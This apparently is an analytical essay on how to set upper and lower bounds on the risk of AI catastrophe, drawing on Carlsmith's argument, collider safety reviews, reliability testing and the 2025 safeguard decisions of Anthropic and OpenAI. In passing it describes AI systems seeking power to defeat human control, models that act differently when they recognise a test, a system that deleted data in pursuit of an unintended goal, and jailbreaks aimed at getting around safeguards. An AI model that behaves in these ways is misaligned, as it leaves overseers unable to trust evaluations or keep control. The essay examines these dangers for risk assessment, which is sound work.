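| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

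Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith considered this figure imprecise and gave a range of 0.1% to 40%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

His argument covers only AI systems that seek power for themselves. A terrorist group might also use an obedient AI system to design a weapon that kills everyone. Counting that risk too can't lower the total, because the chance that at least one of two disasters happens is never less than the chance of either one. So an argument about one route to catastrophe gives a floor for the risk from all routes together.

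The routes to catastrophe that an argument omits may add more risk than the one it covers. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with ours, at 2.6%. He put the chance of catastrophe from human misuse at 8%. Counting both raises his total to at least 8%, or to 10.6% if the two never happen together.

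But 5% is a floor on the total only if it is right for the route that Carlsmith describes. If the correct figure for that route is 1% and the other routes add very little, "at least 5%" is false. Small doubts about each premise can also lower the estimate a lot. Carlsmith's 5% is the product of six probabilities, so reducing each by a fifth lowers it to 1.3%, and halving each lowers it to 0.08%.

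Multiplying the lowest defensible value for each step, instead of the best guess, gives a floor that a skeptic might accept. That floor may be too low to be useful. The $30 billion policy would have to remove 9% of the risk to break even at the bottom of Carlsmith's range (0.1%), but only about 0.02% of it at the top (40%).

### When multiplying goes wrong

Carlsmith could multiply his numbers because each is a conditional probability, the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. The product of these probabilities is the chance that every step happens, even if the steps depend on each other.

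Multiplying unconditional probabilities can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose the river floods the town only if a big storm comes and the levee breaks. The chance of a big storm is 10%. The levee breaks in half of big storms but only 1% of the time otherwise, so its overall chance of breaking is 5.9%. The chance of a flood is 10% of 50%, or 5%. Multiplying 10% by the overall 5.9% gives about 0.6%, which is too low because the levee is much more likely to break in a big storm.

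An expert who can estimate the chance of each step, but not how the steps depend on each other, can still put limits on the chance that all of them happen. If five steps each have a 90% chance and are independent, the chance that all five happen is 0.9^5, or about 59%. If the steps always fail together, it is 90%. If no two steps ever fail together, their 10% chances of failure add up to 50%, which leaves a 50% chance that all five happen. The expert can therefore say only that the chance is between 50% and 90%.

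A floor on the risk depends on the lowest combined probability the steps allow, which can quickly fall to zero as steps are added. If an argument has five steps, each with a probability of 80%, the chance that all five hold is 33% if they are independent, but it could be anywhere from 0% to 80% if we don't know how they are related. Separate estimates for each step can therefore support a floor only when every step is very likely, which is rarely true of a controversial argument about AI.

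Even when people use conditional probabilities, they can easily end up with a number that is too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His colleague Max Harms quotes his account in a reply to Bentham's Bulldog on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to that account, people don't change their minds enough after imagining that an earlier step has happened, and they overlook other possible ways to reach the same stage. They also tend to give middling probabilities, so a long enough list of steps makes almost anything look improbable.

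Bentham's Bulldog got his 2.6% by multiplying five probabilities. He gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents and a 30% chance that ordinary training leaves them dangerously misaligned. If it does, he gave a 30% chance that better methods also fail, a 40% chance that people don't shut the AI down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that it can then kill or disempower everyone.

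He knew about the fallacy and said he had avoided it by imagining each stage on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed. He also pointed out that people make the opposite mistake when they find a detailed story convincing and forget to multiply. Those are fair points, but it's hard to tell whether he adjusted enough. If ordinary training fails, that is some evidence that alignment is hard, so the better methods may be less likely to work than they seemed beforehand. Raising their chance of failure from 30% to 60% doubles his answer to 5.2%.

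Harms shows that splitting a risk estimate into parts can raise it as easily as lower it. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity has to survive it every year. Someone who knows nothing about 2093 might find a 99% chance of survival reasonable for that year and every other. Over a hundred years, that gives a 37% chance of survival and a 63% chance of catastrophe.

The tendency to underestimate does limited harm when setting a floor. If the true risk is 5% and someone's cautious multiplication gives 2%, "at least 2%" is still true. The underestimate becomes a problem when people use the same 2% to argue that the risk can't be higher.

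### Starting from survival instead

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could avoid destruction by AI. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful AI arrives anyway, its goals might keep it from destroying us (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would lead it to do so (oversight). Catastrophe happens only if all four fail, so its probability is the product of the four chances of failure, each conditional on the failures before it.

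They work through several imaginary people's estimates of how likely each safeguard is to succeed:

| Person | Scientific barriers | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Fan of a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
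| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's estimate is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although neither holds an absurd view about any single safeguard. Cappelen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They reason that anyone who gives the scientific barriers and the ban together at most an 80% chance of working must give extremely powerful AI at least a 20% chance. To keep the total risk below 5%, that person must then be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight would succeed.

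This is useful because it makes optimists say what they expect to save us. But the 5% covers a few thousand years, so only part of it is relevant to a ten-year policy. It also includes futures in which people survive but can't make meaningful choices.

The philosopher Leonard Dung raises a more basic difficulty in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, a commentary on the paper. He argues that lists of survival stories tend to overestimate the risk, because people overlook some of the ways things could go well. His example is a world where humanity survives because many superhuman AI systems with bad goals keep each other in check, even though nobody has aligned them or is overseeing them in the usual sense. If the moderate optimist added a fifth safeguard with a 50% chance of working, the estimate of 6.25% would fall to 3.1%.

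Dung doesn't think adding an "other" category fixes an incomplete list of scenarios, since nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of. He recommends listing both ways we could be destroyed and ways we could survive. The first list gives a floor on the risk because it leaves out some ways to be destroyed, and the second gives a ceiling because it leaves out some ways to survive. If the floor is above the ceiling, at least one of them is wrong.

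If Carlsmith's six premises all come true, there is a catastrophe, so the total risk is at least the chance that all six come true. If the four safeguards all fail, something else may still prevent a catastrophe, so the total risk is at most the chance that all four fail. Both bounds assume that the probabilities for the individual steps are right.

On this view, *AI Survival Stories* draws the wrong kind of conclusion with "at least 5%", because its method naturally produces an upper bound. Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% is not a bound in either direction, since he may have missed some ways to survive, which would make it too high, and he left out misuse, which makes it too low.

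### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no method gives a probability of AI extinction that is good enough for policy. There are no past cases of extinction by AI to count. Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids, even though nobody has seen one hit the Earth, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and government will develop. That leaves personal judgment, and the forecasters who explained their reasoning in the 2022 tournament were mostly speculating as anyone might.

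Good judgment in other areas doesn't justify a forecaster's floor on AI risk, because no human could build up a track record long enough to show that a personal floor of 1% is justified. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One knows the true probability of every event. The other does too, but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster would come out ahead, one would have to score about a hundred million predictions under the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under another common rule. So a person can have an excellent track record and still exaggerate tiny risks ten-thousandfold.

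They also suspect that most of the errors are overestimates. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The scoring rules also push estimates up, because forecasters lose much more for dismissing an event that happens than for exaggerating the probability of one that doesn't.

They also make a separate political argument that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", and they count a probability that nobody can justify as such a belief. Their example is a law against releasing AI models openly, which would place large burdens on particular people and companies. Those who bear the burdens deserve an explanation, which a forecaster's intuition does not provide.

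### Tokson's reply

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, answered them in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He thinks their principle would invalidate a large share of existing law, because governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate or guess at the risks. He accepts that AI is more uncertain but sees no reason to treat it differently. When a technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he favors the policy with the least bad worst case. That rule doesn't need a precise probability, but it does need an argument that the risk is at least nontrivial.

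Tokson also denies that experts invent their numbers. He says that one can estimate the probability of each part of the catastrophe from similar things that have already happened, then multiply the probabilities. AI already outperforms people in many narrow areas, for example. AI systems have pursued goals that their designers didn't intend, including one that was supposed to sort data quickly and deleted it instead. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have been going extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

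These comparisons give good reason not to treat any of the steps as impossible. They don't establish whether each step has a 5% or a 50% chance, and across three steps the combined probability would be about 0.01% in the first case and 12.5% in the second. Tokson relies on the surveys for the missing probability. He writes that a majority of AI experts give extinction or its equivalent a probability of at least 10%, but in the 2023 survey this is true only for the most favorable wording.

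### Does the objection defeat floors too?

The objection to point estimates applies almost as strongly to a high lower bound. If nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, a claim of "at least 10%" can't be justified to someone who thinks the risk is 1%.

A low floor is easier to defend because rejecting it takes more confidence. Someone who denies that the risk is at least 0.1% has to be more than 99.9% sure that there will be no catastrophe. Suppose extremely powerful AI has only a 10% chance of arriving in the relevant period, alignment then has a 10% chance of failing, and oversight has a 10% chance of failing if alignment does. The risk is still 0.1%. A lower estimate requires even more optimism about at least one of these steps, and the lack of data and theory that Narayanan and Kapoor describe makes that optimism hard to justify too.

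Ignorance alone doesn't justify a floor. Nobody can rule out that aliens will land within ten years, but that doesn't oblige anyone to give it a 0.1% chance. The case for a floor on AI risk has to rest on reasons to take each step seriously, such as Tokson's examples. Most informed people accept even a floor as low as 0.1%, but a reasonable person can look at those reasons and still side with the strong optimist, at 0.01%.

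Whether that is good enough depends on the policy. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 paper on risk and public decisions, compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching. The paper points out that the engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that rough, contested probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is also a choice. Delaying a launch has only minor downsides, so a rough sense that the danger was real should have been enough. Banning open AI models or halting development has much larger downsides, so supporters need a high lower bound on the risk, the kind most vulnerable to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. Their principle about freedom also applies more strongly to a ban than to paying for safety research.

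Narayanan and Kapoor themselves end their essay with a bounding argument. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Such policies have a break-even probability of about zero, so nobody has to show that the risk is at least some level. As a reader commented, one should also check that the policies help if the risk is high.

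But their rule is too strict as a general guide. Evacuating the town wastes $1 million if the flood risk is negligible, so a council that followed the rule would never evacuate, even if both engineers advised it. For AI, the evidence can support a floor of about 0.1% by 2100 for most informed people, including the skeptical group in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration. It can support a floor of 1% for many AI researchers but not for most superforecasters. At 0.1%, the $30 billion policy is worth its cost only if it removes at least about 9% of the risk, and its supporters would have to explain how ten years of research, testing and inspections could achieve that.

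## What can support a claim that the risk is below some level

An argument that the risk is below some level has to cover every route to catastrophe, including ones nobody has thought of, while an argument that it is above some level can rely on a single route. Someone who opposes the $30 billion policy but accepts that it would remove 1% of the risk has to believe that all the routes together have a probability below 0.9%. Support for that belief could come from a theory implying that catastrophe is very unlikely, or from running the system many times without seeing a failure. Particle physicists have tried the theoretical approach in the most detail.

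### The collider reviews

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared it might destroy the Earth, so the laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the possibilities. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues), considered a black hole that swallows the planet, a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, and a "strangelet". A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter, rich in particles called strange quarks, that might convert ordinary matter it touched into more of itself.

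Their main case against strangelets is theoretical. For a disaster to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, and even tiny lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm. The lumps would need a negative charge, because a positive lump would attract electrons and do no harm. RHIC would also have to make such a lump, but its collisions are far too hot for a cold, dense object to form easily. Extrapolating from earlier experiments, they estimated one dangerous strangelet per 10^46 collisions. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so the chance of making one was about 2 × 10^-35.

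They also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, including on the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it. If one of those collisions had left a dangerous strangelet on the surface, the Moon would no longer exist in its present form. The ceiling this puts on RHIC's risk depends on which lunar collisions count as similar:

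| Lunar collisions treated as similar to RHIC's | Ceiling on the risk over ten years |
|---|---|
| Iron hitting iron, at lower energy | 2 in 100 billion |
| Nuclei as heavy as gold hitting iron, at lower energy | 2 in a million |
| Iron hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Nuclei as heavy as gold hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | 100% |

The collisions most like RHIC's are too rare on the Moon to set an upper bound on the risk. The lowest figure holds only if lower-energy iron collisions are at least as likely as RHIC's to make strangelets. Jaffe and colleagues had good reasons to think so, but those reasons are again theoretical.

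*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) uses the supernova rate to limit the risk from strangelets at RHIC. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, any strangelet produced would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up. RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave one almost at rest, so the paper considers cosmic rays that hit each other head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in newly forming stars and destroy them, which would look like extra supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and this limits the risk to 2 in 100 million over RHIC's ten years.

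Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that this ceiling fails if strangelets last long enough to start consuming the Earth but decay before they reach a star. Kent described ways the ceilings could fail in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, though none affects the theoretical case.

### Kent's objection

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thought the true risk might well be zero, but he argued in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that the upper bounds were too high to reassure anyone by themselves. The risk could lie anywhere below a bound, so Kent asked whether we would go ahead if we knew it was exactly that high. With six billion people alive, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. A bound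 of 1 in 100,000 allows for up to 60,000 expected deaths.

The physicists had not made this comparison. An early version of the Brookhaven review said a ceiling of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", a phrase the reviewers dropped after Kent criticized it. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. But if the risk were at their ceiling, RHIC would make an average of one dangerous strangelet in that time, with a 63% chance of making at least one.

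De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the ceiling by the world's population. He would be right if Kent had been predicting 120 deaths, but Kent was calculating an upper limit. The ceiling alone doesn't rule out 120 deaths, so anyone who thinks the real number is far lower has to get that confidence from the theory.

Kent proposed a much stricter standard. British rules for nuclear waste sites aimed to keep the risk of accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people below one in a million per year. He calculated that, to be consistent with this, the risk of killing everyone would have to be below about 10^-15 per year, or 10^-22 if future generations count.

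He conceded that this ignores the benefits of the experiment, which a break-even calculation includes. Canceling RHIC would have removed its risk, but the science would have been lost too. At $10 million per life, 120 deaths come to $1.2 billion, so the supernova ceiling justifies running the collider only if the science was worth more than that. Under the 1 in 100,000 ceiling, the science would have to be worth more than $600 billion. If people could trust the theory, its estimate of 2 × 10^-35 would justify running the collider for science of almost any value.

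### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for how much to trust it. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report calculates only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is right. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, but the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk. This brings the total to about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

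Nearly all of that total comes from the possibility of a mistake, so a more favorable calculation hardly changes it. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists published no odds for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the more powerful machine near Geneva. But one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of a probability below 10^-40. If the argument behind that figure has even a tiny chance of being wrong, it makes no practical difference whether the calculated probability is 10^-40 or 10^-20.

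Serious mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The supernova argument takes about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

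RHIC had been running for five years before anyone noticed a gap in its safety case. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

A flawed argument can generally overstate a risk as easily as understate it, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more. The formula's weak point is that nobody knows how to estimate P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A machine may still be safe even if the proof of its safety contains a mistake. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues imagine that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000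 chance of being flawed. P(X | not A) would then have to be below 0.15%, which they thought too bold to assume without further argument. A physicist could reply that disaster would still require several unlikely things to be true at once, so the probability may be lower than 0.15%.

Several independent arguments support a bound better than one longer calculation. The main review of black holes at the LHC gives three. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the ones that cosmic rays make would already have destroyed the Earth. Even if they were stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of all three failing would be one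 in a billion. The arguments share some physics, so the true figure is higher.

No theory of AI is comparable to the physics behind these reviews. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar complaint about probabilities of AI catastrophe generally. But an upper bound on AI risk could be much higher than the colliders' and still settle some decisions. Suppose a reader thinks a published argument that advanced AI can't cause a catastrophe has a 90% chance of being sound, and would return to an earlier estimate of 5% if it were flawed. The risk is then 10% of 5%, or 0.5%, which is below the $30 billion policy's break-even level of 0.9%. With a 20% chance of a flaw, the risk is 1% and the policy is worth its cost. A reader who started at Irving's 50% would have to be more than 98% sure that the argument was sound for the risk to fall below the break-even level.

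### The rule of three

Testing doesn't require a theory of why a system is safe. Suppose the system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find a 95% ceiling, look for the value of p at which a clean run of that length would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

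p ≈ 3/n.

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 3/n on its probability, at 95% confidence. So 300 trials without the event support a bound of 1%, and a bound of one in a million requires three million trials. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a clinical trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a stroke, the risk of a stroke could still be as high as 1 in 500.

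A 95% ceiling means that if p were above it, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The chance that p is below the ceiling also depends on what people knew beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%. The lunar ceilings didn't meet the 95% standard, because they correspond to a risk at which an average of one dangerous strangelet would have formed on the Moon. Kent noted in 2015 that the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving at that risk. A 95% ceiling needs an average of three, so it would be three times as high.

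To limit the total risk, the ceiling per trial also has to be multiplied by the number of times people will use the system. If a single failure would be catastrophic, a ceiling of one in a million per use is too high for a billion uses, because it allows up to a thousand expected failures. Keeping the ceiling on total risk at 1% requires about 300 trials without a failure for every future use.

We have very few trials of AI as a whole. ChatGPT was released about four years ago, and there has been no AI catastrophe since. If we treat those years as four independent trials and solve the equation exactly, they are compatible with a risk of up to 53% per year. Even that bound assumes the risk is the same every year, but the systems keep becoming more capable. Tegmark and Bostrom's point also applies, because nobody would be left to count the years after an extinction.

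### Limits of reliability testing

Aviation engineers ran into these limits decades ago. Regulators wanted critical systems on airliners to fail catastrophically less than once per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some time without failure. This observer should give only even odds that the program will run that long again without failing. To give even odds on a billion more hours, the observer would need to see a billion hours of testing without failure, which would take about 114,000 years.

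Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They found that if a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years on one machine and 114 years on 10,000.

Fixing every fault that testing reveals doesn't show that the risk is below a given level. The faults that cause errors often show up first, and the errors from the remaining ones can be extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need a new run of trials without failures before they can trust the repaired system.

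Having several teams write the same program and using the majority output also doesn't help much. Different programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so one can't multiply their failure rates. An AI company that uses one model to check another could have the same problem.

Computers have since become much faster. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that engineers could now simulate enormous amounts of testing, but that the main doubt had shifted to whether the test setup and the method of judging the answers were right. They also denied that they had ever set a fixed limit on what testing can show. This shift matters even more for AI, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. It may be able to afford three million trials, but it is harder to determine what those trials prove.

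### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Testers usually have some evidence about a program before they test it, such as how it was built or how similar programs have performed. Bayesian methods combine this evidence with the test results, but they normally require a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people can justify one. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, considers every prior distribution that fits them, and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*).

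Suppose an assessor needs the failure rate to be at most one in a million and is already 90% confident that it is at most one in 10 million. The worst prior that fits this belief puts the 90% at exactly one in 10 million and the other 10% just above one in a million, where an unacceptable system is hardest to catch. After n clean trials, the odds that the system is acceptable are

(0.9 / 0.1) × e^(n × 0.0000009).

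An assessor who starts out 90% confident reaches 95% after about 830,000 clean trials, while one who starts at 50% needs about 3.3 million. Earlier evidence can therefore replace some of the testing, but only if it justifies starting at 90%.

The method can also allow for doubts about independence. Salako and Zhao found that a long clean run can then eventually reduce an assessor's confidence. If failures come in clusters, an unreliable system may also succeed many times in a row, so a very long clean run may indicate clustering rather than reliability. In some of their scenarios, a few failures would have been more reassuring than none.

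Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the approach to the chance that software will handle its next tasks without failing, including when it has already failed some tests. They stress that the most cautious prior for one claim may not be the most cautious for another. An assessor therefore can't assume that a prior that is cautious about the failure rate is also cautious about next year's performance.

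### Where AI breaks the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble real use. For ordinary chatbot failures, developers can come fairly close by testing on questions that users have asked before. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that estimates the probability of a harmful response to each test question, rather than only recording whether the model failed once. It then fits a curve to the highest of these probabilities and extrapolates to the much larger number of questions that the model will face after release. During a release, developers can track the highest probability seen so far as a warning of how close the model is to failing.

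This method can provide some information about failures too rare to show up in testing, but it produces a forecast, not an upper bound. The paper leaves measures of uncertainty to later work, and its method assumes that future questions will resemble past ones. That assumption is reasonable for questions about how to make a weapon, which people have asked before, but much less so for the catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument, where an AI system gains enough power to defeat human control. No earlier user has put a model in that position, and nobody can safely test it.

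AI trials are also far from independent, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses and many test questions are slight variations of each other. Suppose three million trials fall into groups of 1,000, and the trials in each group always pass or fail together. They then count as only 3,000 independent trials, and the ceiling rises from one in a million to one in 1,000.

The most serious problem is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test conditions and reduced pollution only then. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but training could produce similar behavior in a model that can tell tests from real use. Language models have sometimes output text during a test saying that they appeared to be in a test.

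Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 99% of them. Only 30,000 of three million clean trials are then informative, and the ceiling is one in 10,000. If it recognizes every test, clean trials give no ceiling at all. A safe model and a dangerous one that always recognizes the test would both pass every time, so passing doesn't distinguish them. A tester who initially saw a 5% chance that the model was the dangerous kind should still see at least a 5% chance after three million clean trials.

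The formula from *Probing the Improbable* applies here, with A now meaning that the tests are valid. If there is a 5% chance that they are invalid, and a 20% chance of catastrophe in that case, the risk is at least 1%, however many tests the model passes. That is above the 0.9% at which the $30 billion policy breaks even. To show that the risk is below 0.9%, testers would need evidence that the model behaves the same way when it has no reason to suspect a test.

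## How AI companies decide when they cannot rule a danger out

AI companies release new models every few months, which leaves far too little time for the testing needed to put a tight upper bound on the risk. For some of the worst dangers, Anthropic and OpenAI have instead tried to decide in advance what they will do while the risk is still uncertain. Both set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company has promised stronger safeguards, and test important new models to see whether they have reached them.

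### What happens when the tests are unclear

Some models will be too close to the line for tests to show which side they are on, so the company needs a default. It could add safeguards only if tests show that a model has crossed the line, in which case anyone who wants safeguards would have to establish a lower bound on the model's ability. Or it could add safeguards unless tests show that the model is below the line, and anyone who wants to omit them would have to establish an upper bound. When the results are inconclusive, the company would leave safeguards out under the first default and add them under the second.

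Anthropic chose the second. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in May 2025, allowed the company to release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise the company had to use a stricter set, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). A model that was probably below the thresholds but close to them would therefore also get the stricter set.

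A ceiling on what a model can do is easier to test than a ceiling on p, the probability of catastrophe, because a company can count how many questions about viruses the model answers correctly. But the two ceilings are different, since a model that exceeds the capability ceiling causes harm only if somebody tries to misuse it and succeeds, and staying under the ceiling for biological weapons doesn't rule out other dangers. The capability ceiling only determines which safeguards the company will use against one kind of danger.

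### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was unclear whether the model had reached the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company reached its decision. It had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold, but had noticed some improvement on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from it reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic also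 tested a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, and found that it had improved less and was not near the threshold.

None of this showed that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model needed the stronger safeguards. It used them because it "could not rule out the need". Anthropic explained that as models get closer to a threshold, working out which side they are on takes longer. The company might remove the safeguards if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

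The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that read a conversation as it happens and block a narrow range of dangerous information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic aimed them mostly at "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably get around a model's defenses, because its experts thought would-be attackers would need help many times over a long project. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to make the model harder to steal. One limits how fast data can leave its systems, which would slow a theft because the model's files are very large.

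The classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions, and running them takes extra computing power, which Anthropic called "moderate". To reduce the burden on some researchers, Anthropic let organizations it had vetted apply for exemptions. It had also started building the safeguards before it knew whether it would need them, partly for the practice. Much of the work was therefore done by the time the tests came back unclear, which made going ahead a fairly easy choice.

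The company still needed an upper bound on Claude Opus 4's capabilities, though a higher one, because it had to determine that the model did not require ASL-4, a stricter level in its policy. A company that treats a model as if it had crossed one threshold must still decide whether the model has crossed the next, where the safeguards cost more and a mistake could be worse.

### ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the test results in some detail:

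| Test | ChatGPT agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments, 350 questions | Above the human average, but no better than earlier models | Human average: 40% |
| Correcting faulty laboratory procedures, 108 questions | Best of the models tested, but below the experts | Median expert: 42%; experts' consensus: 54% |
| Obscure practical knowledge about making biological threats | Above a strong expert, but below the consensus | 80th-percentile PhD expert: 63%; experts' consensus: 80% |
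| Very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature, 10 questions | 4 correct | OpenAI's earlier model o3: 1.5 correct on average |

The biosecurity organization SecureBio, which ran the last of these tests, also found that the agent could partly complete a task that would let an attacker evade existing controls and obtain a pathogen. Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with a version that didn't refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, especially for graduate students and others who already had laboratory experience. But it got details wrong, and they judged these errors could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

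These results could be read either way. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold, but rated it High anyway. It reasoned that earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that a series of small improvements can take a model past it even if no single one looks important. A company that waits for a clear jump from one model to the next might never act, even if its models improve a lot overall.

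That is a good reason to act somewhere near the threshold, but it doesn't show that this was the right model to start with. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on the release, observes that the agent performs similarly to o3 on OpenAI's own tests. If o3 was also near the threshold, much of the case for extra safeguards already applied to it.

The tests may also have understated what the model could do. OpenAI described its results as a lower bound because better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more ability. During two of SecureBio's tests, the agent stopped doing long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores fell below o3's. A low score may only show that the testers didn't get the best out of a model, so even a very good set of tests supports a lower bound on capability more easily than an upper bound.

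OpenAI's precautions included refusing requests that might help someone make a biological weapon and sending suspicious ones to experts for review. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who said the company couldn't be sure the model would enable a novice to make such a weapon, but thought that releasing it without these measures would have been "deeply irresponsible". The precautions presumably also burden legitimate biologists, whom the experts expected to benefit most from the model.

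When OpenAI released GPT-5 the following month, it again said it lacked definitive evidence and took the same precaution. A company that cannot rule out a danger for one model will rarely be able to do so for a more capable successor, so a temporary precaution easily becomes permanent.

### How sure a company has to be

Neither company said how likely it was that its model had crossed the line, and they may not have needed to. The break-even calculation also works for this decision if p is replaced by the probability that the model has crossed the line.

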